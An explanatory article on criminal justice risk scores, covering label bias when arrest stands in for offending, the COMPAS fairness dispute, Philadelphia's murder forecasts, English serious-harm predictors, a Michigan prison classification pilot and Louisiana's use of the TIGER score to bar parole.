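The most accurate risk score based only on a person's district gives everyone in Northgate a 23% chance of arrest and everyone in Southgate 9%. A cut-off of 20% makes everyone in Northgate high risk and no one in Southgate, though the two groups offend equally often. Even if all 1,000 people in Southgate offended, the police would arrest only 200 of them, and Southgate would still score lower than Northgate.

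This is label bias, the error that arises when a proxy records the outcome of interest more fully for some groups than for others. If police everywhere missed the same share of offences and arrested nobody by mistake, every score would be too low as a forecast of offending, but the ranking would be right. Removing the district from the formula only partly fixes the bias, because people in Northgate also have more past arrests, and nearly every score counts those.

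Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel cite a study that measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones. Police wrote more tickets in some neighbourhoods than in others for the same amount of speeding.

### A predictor that makes the score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) showed in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that adding a fact about a person can make a risk score worse when its target is a proxy. Designers often assume an extra fact can't hurt, because a good statistical procedure will ignore it if it is useless. The paper's main example is neighbourhood.

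Suppose Northgate and Southgate each have 1,000 busy offenders, who committed four offences each over the past few years, and 1,000 occasional offenders, who committed two. As before, an offence leads to arrest half the time in Northgate and a fifth of the time in Southgate. An occasional offender has two arrests on record only if both offences led to arrest. The chance of that is 25% in Northgate (½ × ½) but only 4% in Southgate (⅕ × ⅕), so people with exactly two arrests in Southgate are usually busy offenders. Suppose also that 80% of busy offenders and 20% of occasional ones commit one more offence in the next two years.

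| People with two past arrests (invented figures) | Northgate | Southgate |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 625 | 194 |
| Busy offenders | 375 (60%) | 154 (79%) |
| Will offend again | 350 (56%) | 131 (68%) |
| Police will arrest again | 175 (28%) | 26 (13%) |
| Score from past arrests alone | 25% | 25% |
| Score from past arrests and district | 28% | 13% |

Adding the district improves the forecast of arrests but ranks the two groups in the wrong order for offending. People in Southgate are more likely to offend, yet they now score less than half as high as the other group. The score without the district is less misleading about offending because it rates the two groups equally.

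*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) quotes Sandra Mayson on her time as a public defender in New Orleans. She recalls that three past arrests on a Black man's record "suggested only that he had been living in New Orleans", while three on a white man's record suggested that he was really bad news.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved a general rule. Let Y be offending, Y′ arrest, X the predictors already in the score and Z the one a designer might add. If the prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives forecasts of offending that are at least as accurate (in squared error) whenever

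sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = − sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

The designer should drop Z if, among people with the same values on the other predictors, it is associated with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. Not every neighbourhood variable meets this condition. In the simulation, the model without neighbourhood did better only when neighbourhood had a weak effect on offending. If arrests differed from offences only by random noise, extra predictors would generally help, as designers assume.

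Arrest data reveal only one of the two signs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced this problem when they used real records of 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They had data on actual rearrests but had to simulate reoffending, using a formula in which they set the effect of neighbourhood themselves. Whether to include neighbourhood then depended on the value they assumed.

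### Arrests for violence

Researchers who worry about label bias often test scores on violent arrests alone, partly because officers have less discretion about whether to make them. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined whether these arrests are a reliable proxy for violent offending. They used police reports of violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, limited to cases with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The reports describe the offender even when nobody was arrested, so the researchers could calculate how often each kind of incident led to an arrest.

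| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for every offence, contrary to what most critics of risk scores would expect. Much of the gap comes from differences between places. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, Black and white offenders were arrested at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders.

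Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into the less serious kinds of violence when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations with their data. Some police agencies may also fail to report incidents that end without an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look high. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each incident, the remaining link between race and arrest was mostly small, and it changed direction depending on which incidents they included.

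A violence score trained on rearrests in Tennessee would therefore probably underestimate the risk posed by people in Memphis. It would also underestimate the risk posed by likely rapists compared with people likely to commit aggravated assault, since rape cases are far less likely to lead to an arrest. These figures cover only crimes the police know about. Police learned of only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019, according to survey estimates that Fogliato and colleagues cite. If about half of those led to an arrest, roughly one violent offence in five would show up in an arrest record.

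The best contrary evidence compares arrests with what victims say. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded from such a comparison in 2018 that violent arrests could be an almost racially unbiased measure of involvement in crime. Beck (2021) repeated the comparison for the Bureau of Justice Statistics in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*. He used the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a large sample of American households about crimes against them, including those they never reported to the police.

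| Nonfatal violent crime, 2018 | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders described by victims | 52% | 29% |
| Offenders in incidents reported to police | 48% | 35% |
| People arrested | 46% | 33% |

If police arrested Black people for violence they did not commit, or ignored white offenders on a large scale, the Black share of arrests should be well above the share victims describe. It is slightly above the share for all incidents and slightly below the share for reported ones, and neither difference is statistically significant. For rape, robbery and aggravated assault together, victims described 36% of offenders as Black, the same as the share of arrests. (The comparison is weaker for Hispanic people, whom victims often could not identify.)

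This is good evidence against the claim that racial bias in policing explains most of the racial gap in violent arrests, but much weaker evidence that arrest is a sound target for a score. The national shares could match perfectly even if police in Memphis arrested half as many offenders as police in Nashville, and a score has to rank individual people from both cities.

### Drug offences and hidden crime

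Some offences, such as drug use and drunk driving, usually have no victim to report them. Surveys can check arrests for these offences directly by asking people what they have done and whether the police arrested them. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, found that among men who admitted to these offences, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to report an arrest.

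To find out how much this affects existing scores, researchers calculated four scores for each of 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, covering 1992 to 2012. When they matched Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records, the scores of Black people were only slightly higher.

Zilka and colleagues then estimated the offences missing from arrest records. The basic calculation divides the number of arrests by the arrest rate. If police made 20 arrests for drug use in some group, and surveys suggest that 2% of drug users in that group are arrested, the group has about 1,000 offences, of which 980 are hidden. They used a survey of drug use for drug and drunk-driving offences, and the victim survey for violent and property crime. They assigned the hidden offences at random within each group, weighted towards people with more arrests for the same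 crime. They then matched people again on their estimated offending.

| Score | Black–white gap, similar arrests | Black–white gap, similar estimated offending |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Virginia's pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| OGRS3, a British reconviction score | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The gaps are percentages of each score's full range. On the PSA's scale from 1 to 6, a gap of 7.1% is about a third of a point, so it would mostly affect people close to a cut-off. The change between the columns is the important result, because an auditor who compared people with similar arrest records would have missed most of the gap.

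The size of the second gap is uncertain. Zilka and colleagues applied national arrest rates to one Texas county and had no data on which individuals had committed the hidden offences. When they varied their assumptions about this, the Black–white gap persisted, but the results for Hispanic people changed so much that they probably mean little.

Together, these studies suggest judging arrest as a proxy by how many offences it captures and how evenly it captures them. Arrest does well on both for murder. It captures rapes by Black and white offenders fairly evenly but misses a great many. Arrest records are more complete for assault, but their completeness varies between cities, and for drug offences they are both incomplete and uneven. A score that predicts any arrest combines all these offences, and because public order and drug arrests are so common, much of the data behind it comes from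 offences for which arrest is a poor guide.

### Whether arrest creates the risk factors

The examples so far have treated an arrest as a record of what someone did, but an arrest may also change the person. Many scores rate people as higher risk if they have friends who break the law or attitudes that excuse crime. Seth Prins, an epidemiologist, tested whether arrests increase these supposed causes of crime.

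*What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, describes the study, which used interviews with 500 boys from Pittsburgh public schools, conducted when they were between 7 and 28 years old. Interviewers asked about their attitudes to stealing, fighting and selling drugs, how often they had done these things, and how many of their friends had. All three measures were higher after each arrest or conviction. Prins controlled for school performance, mental health, parents and neighbourhood, and some of his models also accounted for unmeasured differences between the boys that stayed constant over time.

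Those models can't rule out everything. A boy who falls in with a new group of friends at 15 may have an arrest that year and worse attitudes the next, and his friends could be the cause of both. Still, if Prins is right, a high score partly reflects what earlier arrests did to someone. That need not make the score wrong about the future, because the boy may really be more likely to offend. But it undermines the idea that the score measures a trait he brought with him. It also means that a formula built on people who already have records may not suit those who have never had one. (Supervision can feed back into a score in other ways, which a later section covers.)

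### Why validation misses the gap

Validation compares a score with its proxy, in this case arrest, so the first Northgate and Southgate score would pass perfectly. It predicted arrest rates of 23% and 9%, which are the rates an agency would find. Testing on a larger sample or on new people wouldn't help, because the same police produce the test data. In their review of the field, *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) point out that most tests for racial bias in risk scores effectively treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending. They found little research that tried to measure how much bias this causes.

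Both sides of the best-known dispute about risk scores had this problem, because both used rearrest to measure reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that among people with no new arrest within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score, and it concluded that COMPAS was biased. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for both races, because similar shares of Black and white defendants labelled high risk were rearrested.

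Both claims can be true at once. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60% of people labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk are rearrested, but the overall rearrest rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 450 | 150 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 300 | 100 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 50 | 150 |
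| Low risk, not rearrested | 200 | 600 |
| Share of people not rearrested who were labelled high risk | 60% | 14% |

The label means the same in both groups, as Northpointe wanted, but the last row shows the kind of gap ProPublica objected to. Several researchers soon proved that no imperfect score can avoid this conflict if the groups have different base rates. Many people took this to mean that ProPublica's gap was just a by-product of different rates of recidivism.

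But the base rates in the proof were rates of rearrest. ProPublica had counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending because Northpointe's own guide did. Suppose that another 200 people in group B offended without being caught, so that half of each group actually offended. ProPublica's gap would remain. Depending on which 200 they were, between 0% and 20% of the people in group B who didn't offend would have had a high-risk label, still far below the 60% in group A. But Northpointe's defence would fail, because at least a third of the people labelled low risk in group B would have offended, compared with a fifth in group A.

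*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how undetected reoffending could affect measures of racial bias in the Broward County data. The researchers assumed that 12% of white defendants had reoffended undetected, enough to raise the white rate to the recorded Black rate. In most of the scenarios they tried, the racial gaps in error rates were larger than ProPublica had reported. They also found that just 20 undetected white reoffenders, all with a score of 8, would make COMPAS fail a standard test of whether its scores mean the same for both races.

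They then built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data. It appeared to overestimate the risk posed by white offenders, since fewer of them were rearrested than their scores implied. But the apparent overestimate could disappear if only 6.9% of white reoffenders had avoided arrest. An agency that lowered white offenders' scores to match the arrest data might then make its predictions of reoffending less accurate.

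These calculations place the hidden offenders wherever they would change the result most, and assume, for simplicity, that police caught every Black reoffender and arrested nobody by mistake. They show that a fairly small number of missing offences could reverse either side's conclusion, and that we can't determine from arrest records whether those offences took place. They don't show that COMPAS is biased in either direction.

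To avoid checking arrest data against more arrest data, researchers need a measure of offending whose errors have a different source. Bao and colleagues note that other fields have supplemented official records with people's own reports of reoffending. People sometimes forget or lie, and most of the long-running self-report studies follow young people in a few places. But designers could at least test whether a score ranks people the same way when it is built on interviews instead of arrests.

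### The cost of fairness

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) argues that the gap between arrest and offending weakens an objection to fairness rules, which is that forcing a score to treat racial groups more equally makes it less accurate and so leads courts to release more dangerous people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained models on the Broward County data and required one of them to label equal shares of Black and non-Black defendants high risk. Its accuracy at predicting rearrest fell by about 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. They argue that if police arrest Black people too readily, a model that predicts rearrest less accurately may predict offending more accurately.

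They are right that the measured loss isn't necessarily a loss of public safety. But they had no data on offending either, so they couldn't measure the gain they argue for. Equal shares would improve the forecast in Northgate and Southgate, where the two groups offend equally often. Where one group offends more, equal shares could overcorrect.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. For drugs, the figures they cite support them, since Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. For violence, the victim survey points the other way. Victims described 29% of violent offenders as Black, compared with 13% of the population. Some of the studies they cite find no difference in violence after adjusting for poverty and neighbourhood, but that is a finding about causes, and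 a forecast depends on the unadjusted rate. (None of these figures gives the rate among people already facing charges, which is the one a court would need.)

Their argument is therefore stronger for scores that predict any arrest than for scores that predict only violent ones. Yet they also say that courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a violent crime. Labelling equal shares of each race high risk doesn't help courts answer that question if the target still counts drug possession and assault as the same event.

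## Attempts to predict serious harm

A few agencies have tried to predict only serious crimes, instead of counting drug possession and assault as the same outcome. One of the best documented attempts began in 2005, when Philadelphia's probation department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast murder. In 2006 the department's clients made up over 22% of the people arrested for murder in Philadelphia and 16% of the city's 406 murder victims. A typical officer had 150 to 200 cases and saw most people once a month, so the department wanted to know where to concentrate its staff.

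### Forecasting murder in Philadelphia

In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) tried to predict who would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years of starting supervision. They included attempts because whether a gunshot kills someone depends largely on luck and how quickly an ambulance arrives. They used charges rather than convictions because prosecutors often had to drop cases when witnesses didn't appear, sometimes after threats. Police also learn of nearly all killings, which isn't true of most crimes. But fewer than half of the city's murders seemed to lead to an arrest, so many killers would be counted as people who hadn't killed.

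The researchers also gave a political reason. Homicides dominate the news and largely determine how the public judges the department. Vold made a similar case for predicting parole violations, but a homicide is a grave harm as well as an embarrassment to the agency.

The data covered over 66,000 cases, of which the researchers used 30,000 to build the model. Only about 1% of people had the outcome. A conventional formula was almost useless, because it picked out two people in 30,000 and was right about one. The researchers then used random forests, a method that builds hundreds of decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits people into groups, such as those under 23 and those 23 or older, and the method combines the trees' votes to classify each person. Age was the most useful predictor, followed by age at first contact with the adult courts and the number of earlier gun convictions.

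The researchers also had to decide how many false alarms to accept for each murder the model missed. They asked the department's administrators, who would use the forecasts. The administrators eventually agreed that missing a future murderer was about ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. False alarms didn't trouble them much, since a flagged person would get more supervision and services, which might be a good idea anyway.

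The researchers then tested the model on cases they had not used to build it.

| Test cases | Charged with murder or attempted murder | Not charged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 |

About 6.3% of the people the model flagged faced such a charge, compared with 1% of everyone. These test figures show a sixfold improvement over treating everyone alike, rather than the eightfold improvement Berk and colleagues described. The model failed to flag more than half of the people who were charged.

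### Why most of the people flagged do no serious harm

A good model can have a false alarm rate like this. Suppose 10,000 people are on probation, and 100 of them will kill or gravely injure someone within two years. A score sorts all 10,000 into four bands with an AUC of about 0.79, so it ranks people about as well as New York's score for missed court dates.

| Band (invented figures) | People | Will do serious harm | Will not | False alarms per true case |
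|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 200 | 20 | 180 | 9 |
| Second | 800 | 30 | 770 | 26 |
| Third | 2,000 | 30 | 1,970 | 66 |
| Bottom | 7,000 | 20 | 6,980 | 349 |

Even in the top band, nine in ten people will do no serious harm in that time. To identify half of the 100 people who will do serious harm, the agency must flag 1,000 people, 950 of them wrongly.

Where the agency should put the cut-off depends on its cost ratio. If a missed case is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a person whose chance of doing the harm is *p* makes sense when

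p × R > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + R)

For a whole band, this means flagging everyone in it if the number of false alarms per true case is below *R*.

| A missed case is as bad as | Bands flagged | People flagged | Flagged wrongly | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 false alarms | Top | 200 | 180 | 80 |
| 30 false alarms | Top two | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| 100 false alarms | Top three | 3,000 | 2,920 | 20 |

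Every row uses the same people and the same score. As with Pennsylvania's false positives, the right ratio depends on what happens to the people flagged. Berk and colleagues expected many people to find the false positive rate of their forecasts far too high to justify punishment. Philadelphia's judges nevertheless asked for the forecasts to help them decide on bail.

The rule also shows a problem with how the researchers used the administrators' ratio. They adjusted the model until it made about ten false alarms for each murder it missed, which isn't the same as treating a missed murder as ten times as bad as a false alarm. If we count each false alarm in the test as 1 and each missed case as 10, the forecasting errors add up to 2,193 + 1,980 = 4,173. Flagging nobody would have given a total of 3,450, so by the administrators' own ratio, the department would have done better without the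 model.

The forecasts do as much good as harm if a missed murder is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would put the ratio higher when a false alarm only means extra help, so the model may still have been worth using. But the administrators, who had answered ten, probably didn't realise that their ratio implied the forecasts did more harm than good.

### From murder to serious crime

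Because the early models predicted only murder, they also put some people who went on to commit rape or robbery in the less risky category, according to Barnes and Hyatt (2012) in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*. The department widened the target for the system that began scoring every new case in 2009. "High risk" now meant that the model predicted a charge for murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime within two years. The new target arguably came closer to harm, since it covered more of the ways people seriously hurt each other.

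Staffing shaped much of the rest of the model's design, including which crimes counted as serious. The department could closely supervise only about 15% of its cases. Its leaders again asked for a cost ratio of ten to one, but this put far more people in the high-risk group than officers could handle. The latest model used a ratio of about 2.6 to one. Adding burglary or simple assault to the list of serious crimes would also have made the group too large, unless the department shortened the two-year period or lowered the ratio further.

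In the data behind the latest model, 37.8% of the people rated high risk were later charged with a serious crime. The figure for the murder model was 6.3%, but most of the improvement comes from predicting a broader outcome, which was about nine times as common. The latest model identified 61% of the people who committed serious crimes in the data used to build it, but only 35% in a separate, older group from 2001. Some of the people counted as false alarms were charged after the prediction period ended. Within eight years, 45% of the high-risk cases in the 2001 group had led to a new serious charge, compared with 14% of the low-risk ones.

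A forecast helps prevent harm only if the agency using it has an effective response. In 2010 and 2011, researchers randomly assigned 447 high-risk cases to intensive supervision and 385 to a control group. After a year, the two groups did not differ significantly in new charges of any kind, including violent and serious ones, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations. Hyatt and Barnes, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Intensive Supervision*, found that people under intensive supervision absconded more, were charged with more technical violations and were incarcerated more often than the control group.

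More of the flagged people were incarcerated under intensive supervision, which undermines the administrators' reason for choosing a high cost ratio. They had thought false alarms would do little harm because flagged people would receive services. The forecasts may have been more useful for identifying people who could be supervised less. CrimeSolutions reports that in another Philadelphia experiment, lighter supervision of low-risk people had no effect on their later offending.

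### Likelihood and harm in England and Wales

His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), which covers England and Wales, asks separately how likely a person is to reoffend and how likely they are to cause serious harm. HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance* (2026) defines serious harm as a life-threatening or traumatic event from which recovery may be difficult or impossible.

Statistical predictors have estimated the likelihood of reoffending since the early 1990s, but probation staff judge the risk of serious harm themselves. They start from the scores, weigh what makes harm more or less likely in the person's case and how soon it could happen, and then choose one of four levels. "High" means that serious harm could happen at any time, while "very high" means that it will probably happen imminently.

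The guidance gives two examples. Mr Y murdered someone in his early twenties but has spent six years in the community with steady work and a stable relationship, so the assessor rates him low risk. Mr X's worst conviction is for an assault causing actual bodily harm, and his score is medium. But he keeps fighting in prison, and staff found a makeshift weapon in his cell, so the assessor concludes that he could seriously hurt someone at any time. The federal parole guidelines of the 1970s would have treated the seriousness of Mr Y's crime as a reason to hold him longer, whereas the assessor here is judging what he might do next.

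In March 2026 HMPPS revised the guidance to introduce updated predictors. The main one for harm is the Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor, which estimates the chance of a conviction or other formal sanction for a seriously harmful offence within two years. A separate predictor covers less serious violence, such as common assault and harassment. Both use the same labels, but the same label means a very different probability on each predictor.

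| Label | Serious reoffending | Less serious violence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 1% | Under 30% |
| Medium | 1% to 2.99% | 30% to 59% |
| High | 3% to 6.89% | 60% to 79% |
| Very high | 6.9% or more | 80% or more |

The average score for serious reoffending is about 1.6%, and HMPPS tells staff to pay particular attention to scores over 3%. Someone just inside the "very high" band still has a 93% chance of going two years without a sanction for serious reoffending. By the rule above, treating a person differently because of a 3% chance is justified only if a missed case is at least 32 times as bad as a false alarm.

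These predictors aim at harm more directly than most American scores, but they still rely on a proxy, because they count only offences that lead to a sanction. The combined score doesn't cover child neglect or extremist crimes, and HMPPS says it has too little data to know how well the score predicts stalking, coercive control or non-fatal strangulation. Staff can partly compensate by considering evidence the formula leaves out, such as a court order protecting a partner who was afraid to testify.

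HMPPS warns that overriding the scores in domestic abuse cases usually makes predictions less accurate. This may be good advice for predicting reconviction, but it doesn't show whether officers or the scores are better at predicting abuse, because an officer who correctly predicts violence is counted as wrong if the victim never reports it.

### Weighting crimes by harm

Agencies could also count all crimes but give more weight to the most serious. Lawrence Sherman, one of the Philadelphia researchers, developed the Cambridge Crime Harm Index with Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud for this purpose. It weights each offence by the number of days in prison that English sentencing guidelines set as the starting point for a first offender. A murder counts as 5,475 days, or 15 years, and a robbery as 365. If a city had fewer thefts than last year but several more murders, its harm score could rise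 even though its total number of crimes fell.

The weights reflect the judgement of the people who set sentences. This is mainly the Sentencing Council, most of whose members are judges, but Parliament does it for murder. Victims might rank the offences differently. Sentences also reflect blame, so a deliberate wound counts for more than a reckless one even if the injury is the same. But using the starting point for a first offender avoids the problem with Hoffman and Beck's test of long prison sentences, which was that a person's record could lengthen the sentence for the next crime.

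None of the risk scores described so far predicts a weighted total of this kind, but one that did could rank people differently. Suppose a petty theft counts as one day and a grave injury as 1,460. One man has a 60% chance of committing a petty theft, and another has a 2% chance of gravely injuring someone. On a score for any offence, the first man is 30 times the greater risk. On the weighted score, he gets 0.6 days and the second man gets 29.2, which makes the second man almost 50 times the greater risk.

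Rare events remain a problem even with weighting. If 4,000 people in a group of 10,000 commit one theft each and 100 others cause one grave injury each, the weighted total is 150,000 days, and the 100 account for 97% of it. The accuracy of a formula fitted to that total would depend almost entirely on how well it identified those 100 people.

### A check against hospital records

Researchers have checked one child welfare proxy against injuries. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, staff see a score that predicts whether the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years. Like an arrest, a placement partly reflects officials' decisions. In 2020 Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the scores with records from a children's hospital. Children with the highest scores had more hospital visits for injuries, including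 injuries from abuse, than children with low scores.

Hospital staff and caseworkers keep records for different reasons, so this is good evidence that the proxy is related to harm. But a score built on injuries might still pick out different children. Hospital records also miss much neglect, which may leave no injury to treat.

The same check would be harder for a probation score. In child welfare, the score and the hospital record concern the same child, so researchers can match them by name. When a probationer hurts someone, the hospital record is the victim's, and the hospital may not know who caused the wound.

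### Michigan's prison pilot

Prisons can more easily connect violence to the person responsible, since staff often know both the attacker and the victim. The Michigan Department of Corrections scheduled a pilot of a new classification system to start in some of its men's prisons on 1 December 2026. Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation, helped to develop the system. According to *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, a report by the local radio station WHMI that includes the department's press release, the state expects to predict future violence about 30% more accurately. The state uses four security levels for its general prison population. People at higher levels can move around less, and those at lower levels may have more access to job training and education.

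Knutsson (2026), in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*, reports that the system follows fixed rules and that Recidiviz says it doesn't use AI to classify prisoners, although much of the coverage has been about AI. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, points out more important gaps. The state's announcement doesn't say what information the system uses, how the state arrived at 30%, whether staff can override a classification or how anyone will check for bias.

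The announcement also doesn't define violence, so a shove and a stabbing might count equally. A public record of a similar English tool, HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, at least specifies that the tool uses age and past behaviour in custody to estimate how many violent incidents a prisoner may be involved in over the next year.

Without a definition, the 30% could mean several things. If the old system identified 50 of every 100 prisoners who became violent, the new one might identify 65, which would help staff prevent more attacks. Or the new system might make 700 mistakes where the old one made 1,000, mostly by raising fewer false alarms, which would mainly spare peaceful prisoners from unnecessary restrictions.

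Neither is the same as reducing violence by 30%, although the Daily Press article *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) describes the goal as a 30% cut in the risk of future violence. Whether violence falls will depend on what the prisons do with the people the system flags.

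## Old scores put to new uses and given new cut-offs

Officials can change what happens to people with a high score long after the score was designed. In Louisiana, Wisconsin and the federal immigration system, officials attached harsher consequences to existing scores without making them any better at predicting harm.

### TIGER before 2024

Louisiana's prison department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed TIGER with a $1.75 million federal grant, under a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer and one of the tool's creators, told PropublicA and the local newsroom Verite News that the aim was to "treat criminal thinking". Prisons were supposed to give the people scored as highest-risk the most addiction counselling, therapy and job training. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Award Information* describes a 2017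 award of nearly $1 million to pay for services to 1,000 people at moderate to high risk.

The researchers used 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people who had left the state's prisons. Most of the factors they chose describe a prisoner's past, such as work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations, and none reflects what the person has done in prison to change. The outcome they predicted was probably the state's usual measure of recidivism. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Louisiana's Justice Reinvestment Reforms 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026) defines this as a return to its custody within five years, whether for a new sentence or a technical violation.

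LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reports an accuracy of 80% or more for TIGER, compared with 62% for LARNA, the 13-question tool it replaced. About 42% of people were returning to prison at the time, so a forecast that nobody would return would have been right 58% of the time. If the accuracy figures refer to the same outcome, LARNA did little better than that forecast, and TIGER was a real improvement.

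Louisiana had planned to use risk scores for parole before TIGER existed, so parole was not a use that politicians later added to a treatment tool. The Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 195* (2010) listed a low-risk rating among its conditions for parole. Another provision, still in the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, required the department to plan by January 2012 for a single tool that would inform both parole decisions and treatment.

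TIGER's creators also welcomed its use in parole cases. In 2016, before the state adopted the tool, Nordyke helped win parole for Andrew Hundley, who had received a life sentence for a murder he committed at 15. The case for parole included a low TIGER score calculated specially for the hearing. The department began using the scores in parole decisions in 2018. Ed Shihadeh, the sociologist who created TIGER with Nordyke, said that LARNA had rated most prisoners medium risk, so almost no one got out. TIGER put most of them towards the low end.

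At that stage a bad score made parole harder to get but didn't rule it out. A prisoner with a low-risk rating who met several other conditions could get parole with two of a panel's three votes, while others needed all three. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Parole's *Parole Decisions* (2020) listed the score as one of eight things to consider, along with the crime, conduct in prison and plans for release.

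Alonzo Allen was serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun when he went before the parole board in 2021. His risk rating was moderate, and his parole had been revoked twice. His warden praised his work on his addictions, and a board member asked whether the rating might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica spoke to him almost four years later, he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

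### The 2024 law

The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) made a low-risk rating a condition of any parole from 1 August, including for people already in prison. A separate law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after that date. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some were ineligible for parole anyway. By mid-December the parole board had cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the prisoner's score.

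One of these was for Calvin Alexander, who is 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences and had a clean disciplinary record when he learned that his moderate rating made him ineligible. He had once violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and past parole violations weigh heavily in the score. He and Allen had the same rating and similar records.

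Experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar large numbers of prisoners from parole. The federal PATTERN score also limits early release, but Congress planned that use from the start. Nordyke objected that TIGER was meant to direct services to people, not to keep them in prison. His objection is consistent with his work for Hundley, in which he used a low score to get someone out.

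The bill's author, Senator Patrick McMath, cited efficiency, saying that hopeless petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. But the number of hearings had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Governor Jeff Landry cited public safety and blamed the state's violent crime on lenient sentences and a "revolving door" of people returning to prison.

TIGER predicts returns to prison, which makes it an odd choice for a law meant to prevent violence. Nordyke told LSU that none of the second-degree murderers in the data had returned to prison. This must be largely because murderers who get out are usually old, and because boards release only those they trust. Still, a score that predicts returns will tend to bar people with long histories of drug offences and parole violations, regardless of how much harm they are likely to do.

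The law requires a low-risk rating from any validated instrument that the head of the prison department approves, without mentioning TIGER or setting a cut-off. The department could change who may seek parole by approving a different instrument, without another vote. Under LARNA, which rated most people medium risk, the same requirement would have barred far more prisoners.

### What happened to parole

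According to ProPublica, the parole board freed 858 people in the two years before Landry took office and 185 in his first two years, while hearings fell from 1,785 to 714.

The score can explain only part of the fall in paroles. The board granted parole to about 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month after the law took effect in August 2024. But the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a total of 71 for all of 2024, which is also about six a month, so paroles must have fallen before the score became a bar. Landry's appointment of five of the board's seven members is a likelier cause of the early fall. The 2024 law also required unanimous votes and raised the required time without a major disciplinary offence from one year to three.

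Hearings had also been falling for years, from 1,682 in 2019 to 763 in 2023. The board's director attributes this partly to 2017 reforms that made more people eligible, many of whom had since been released. But the count of cancelled hearings understates the score's effect, because it leaves out everyone who never got a hearing date.

Most of the people whose score bars them from parole will leave prison anyway. In 2024, 88% of releases were for "good time", which the law grants automatically for good behaviour, and 1% were by decision of the parole board. The board has begun to review people who are barred from parole by their score but due for automatic release, to see whether they need particular conditions of supervision. This is fairly close to TIGER's original purpose.

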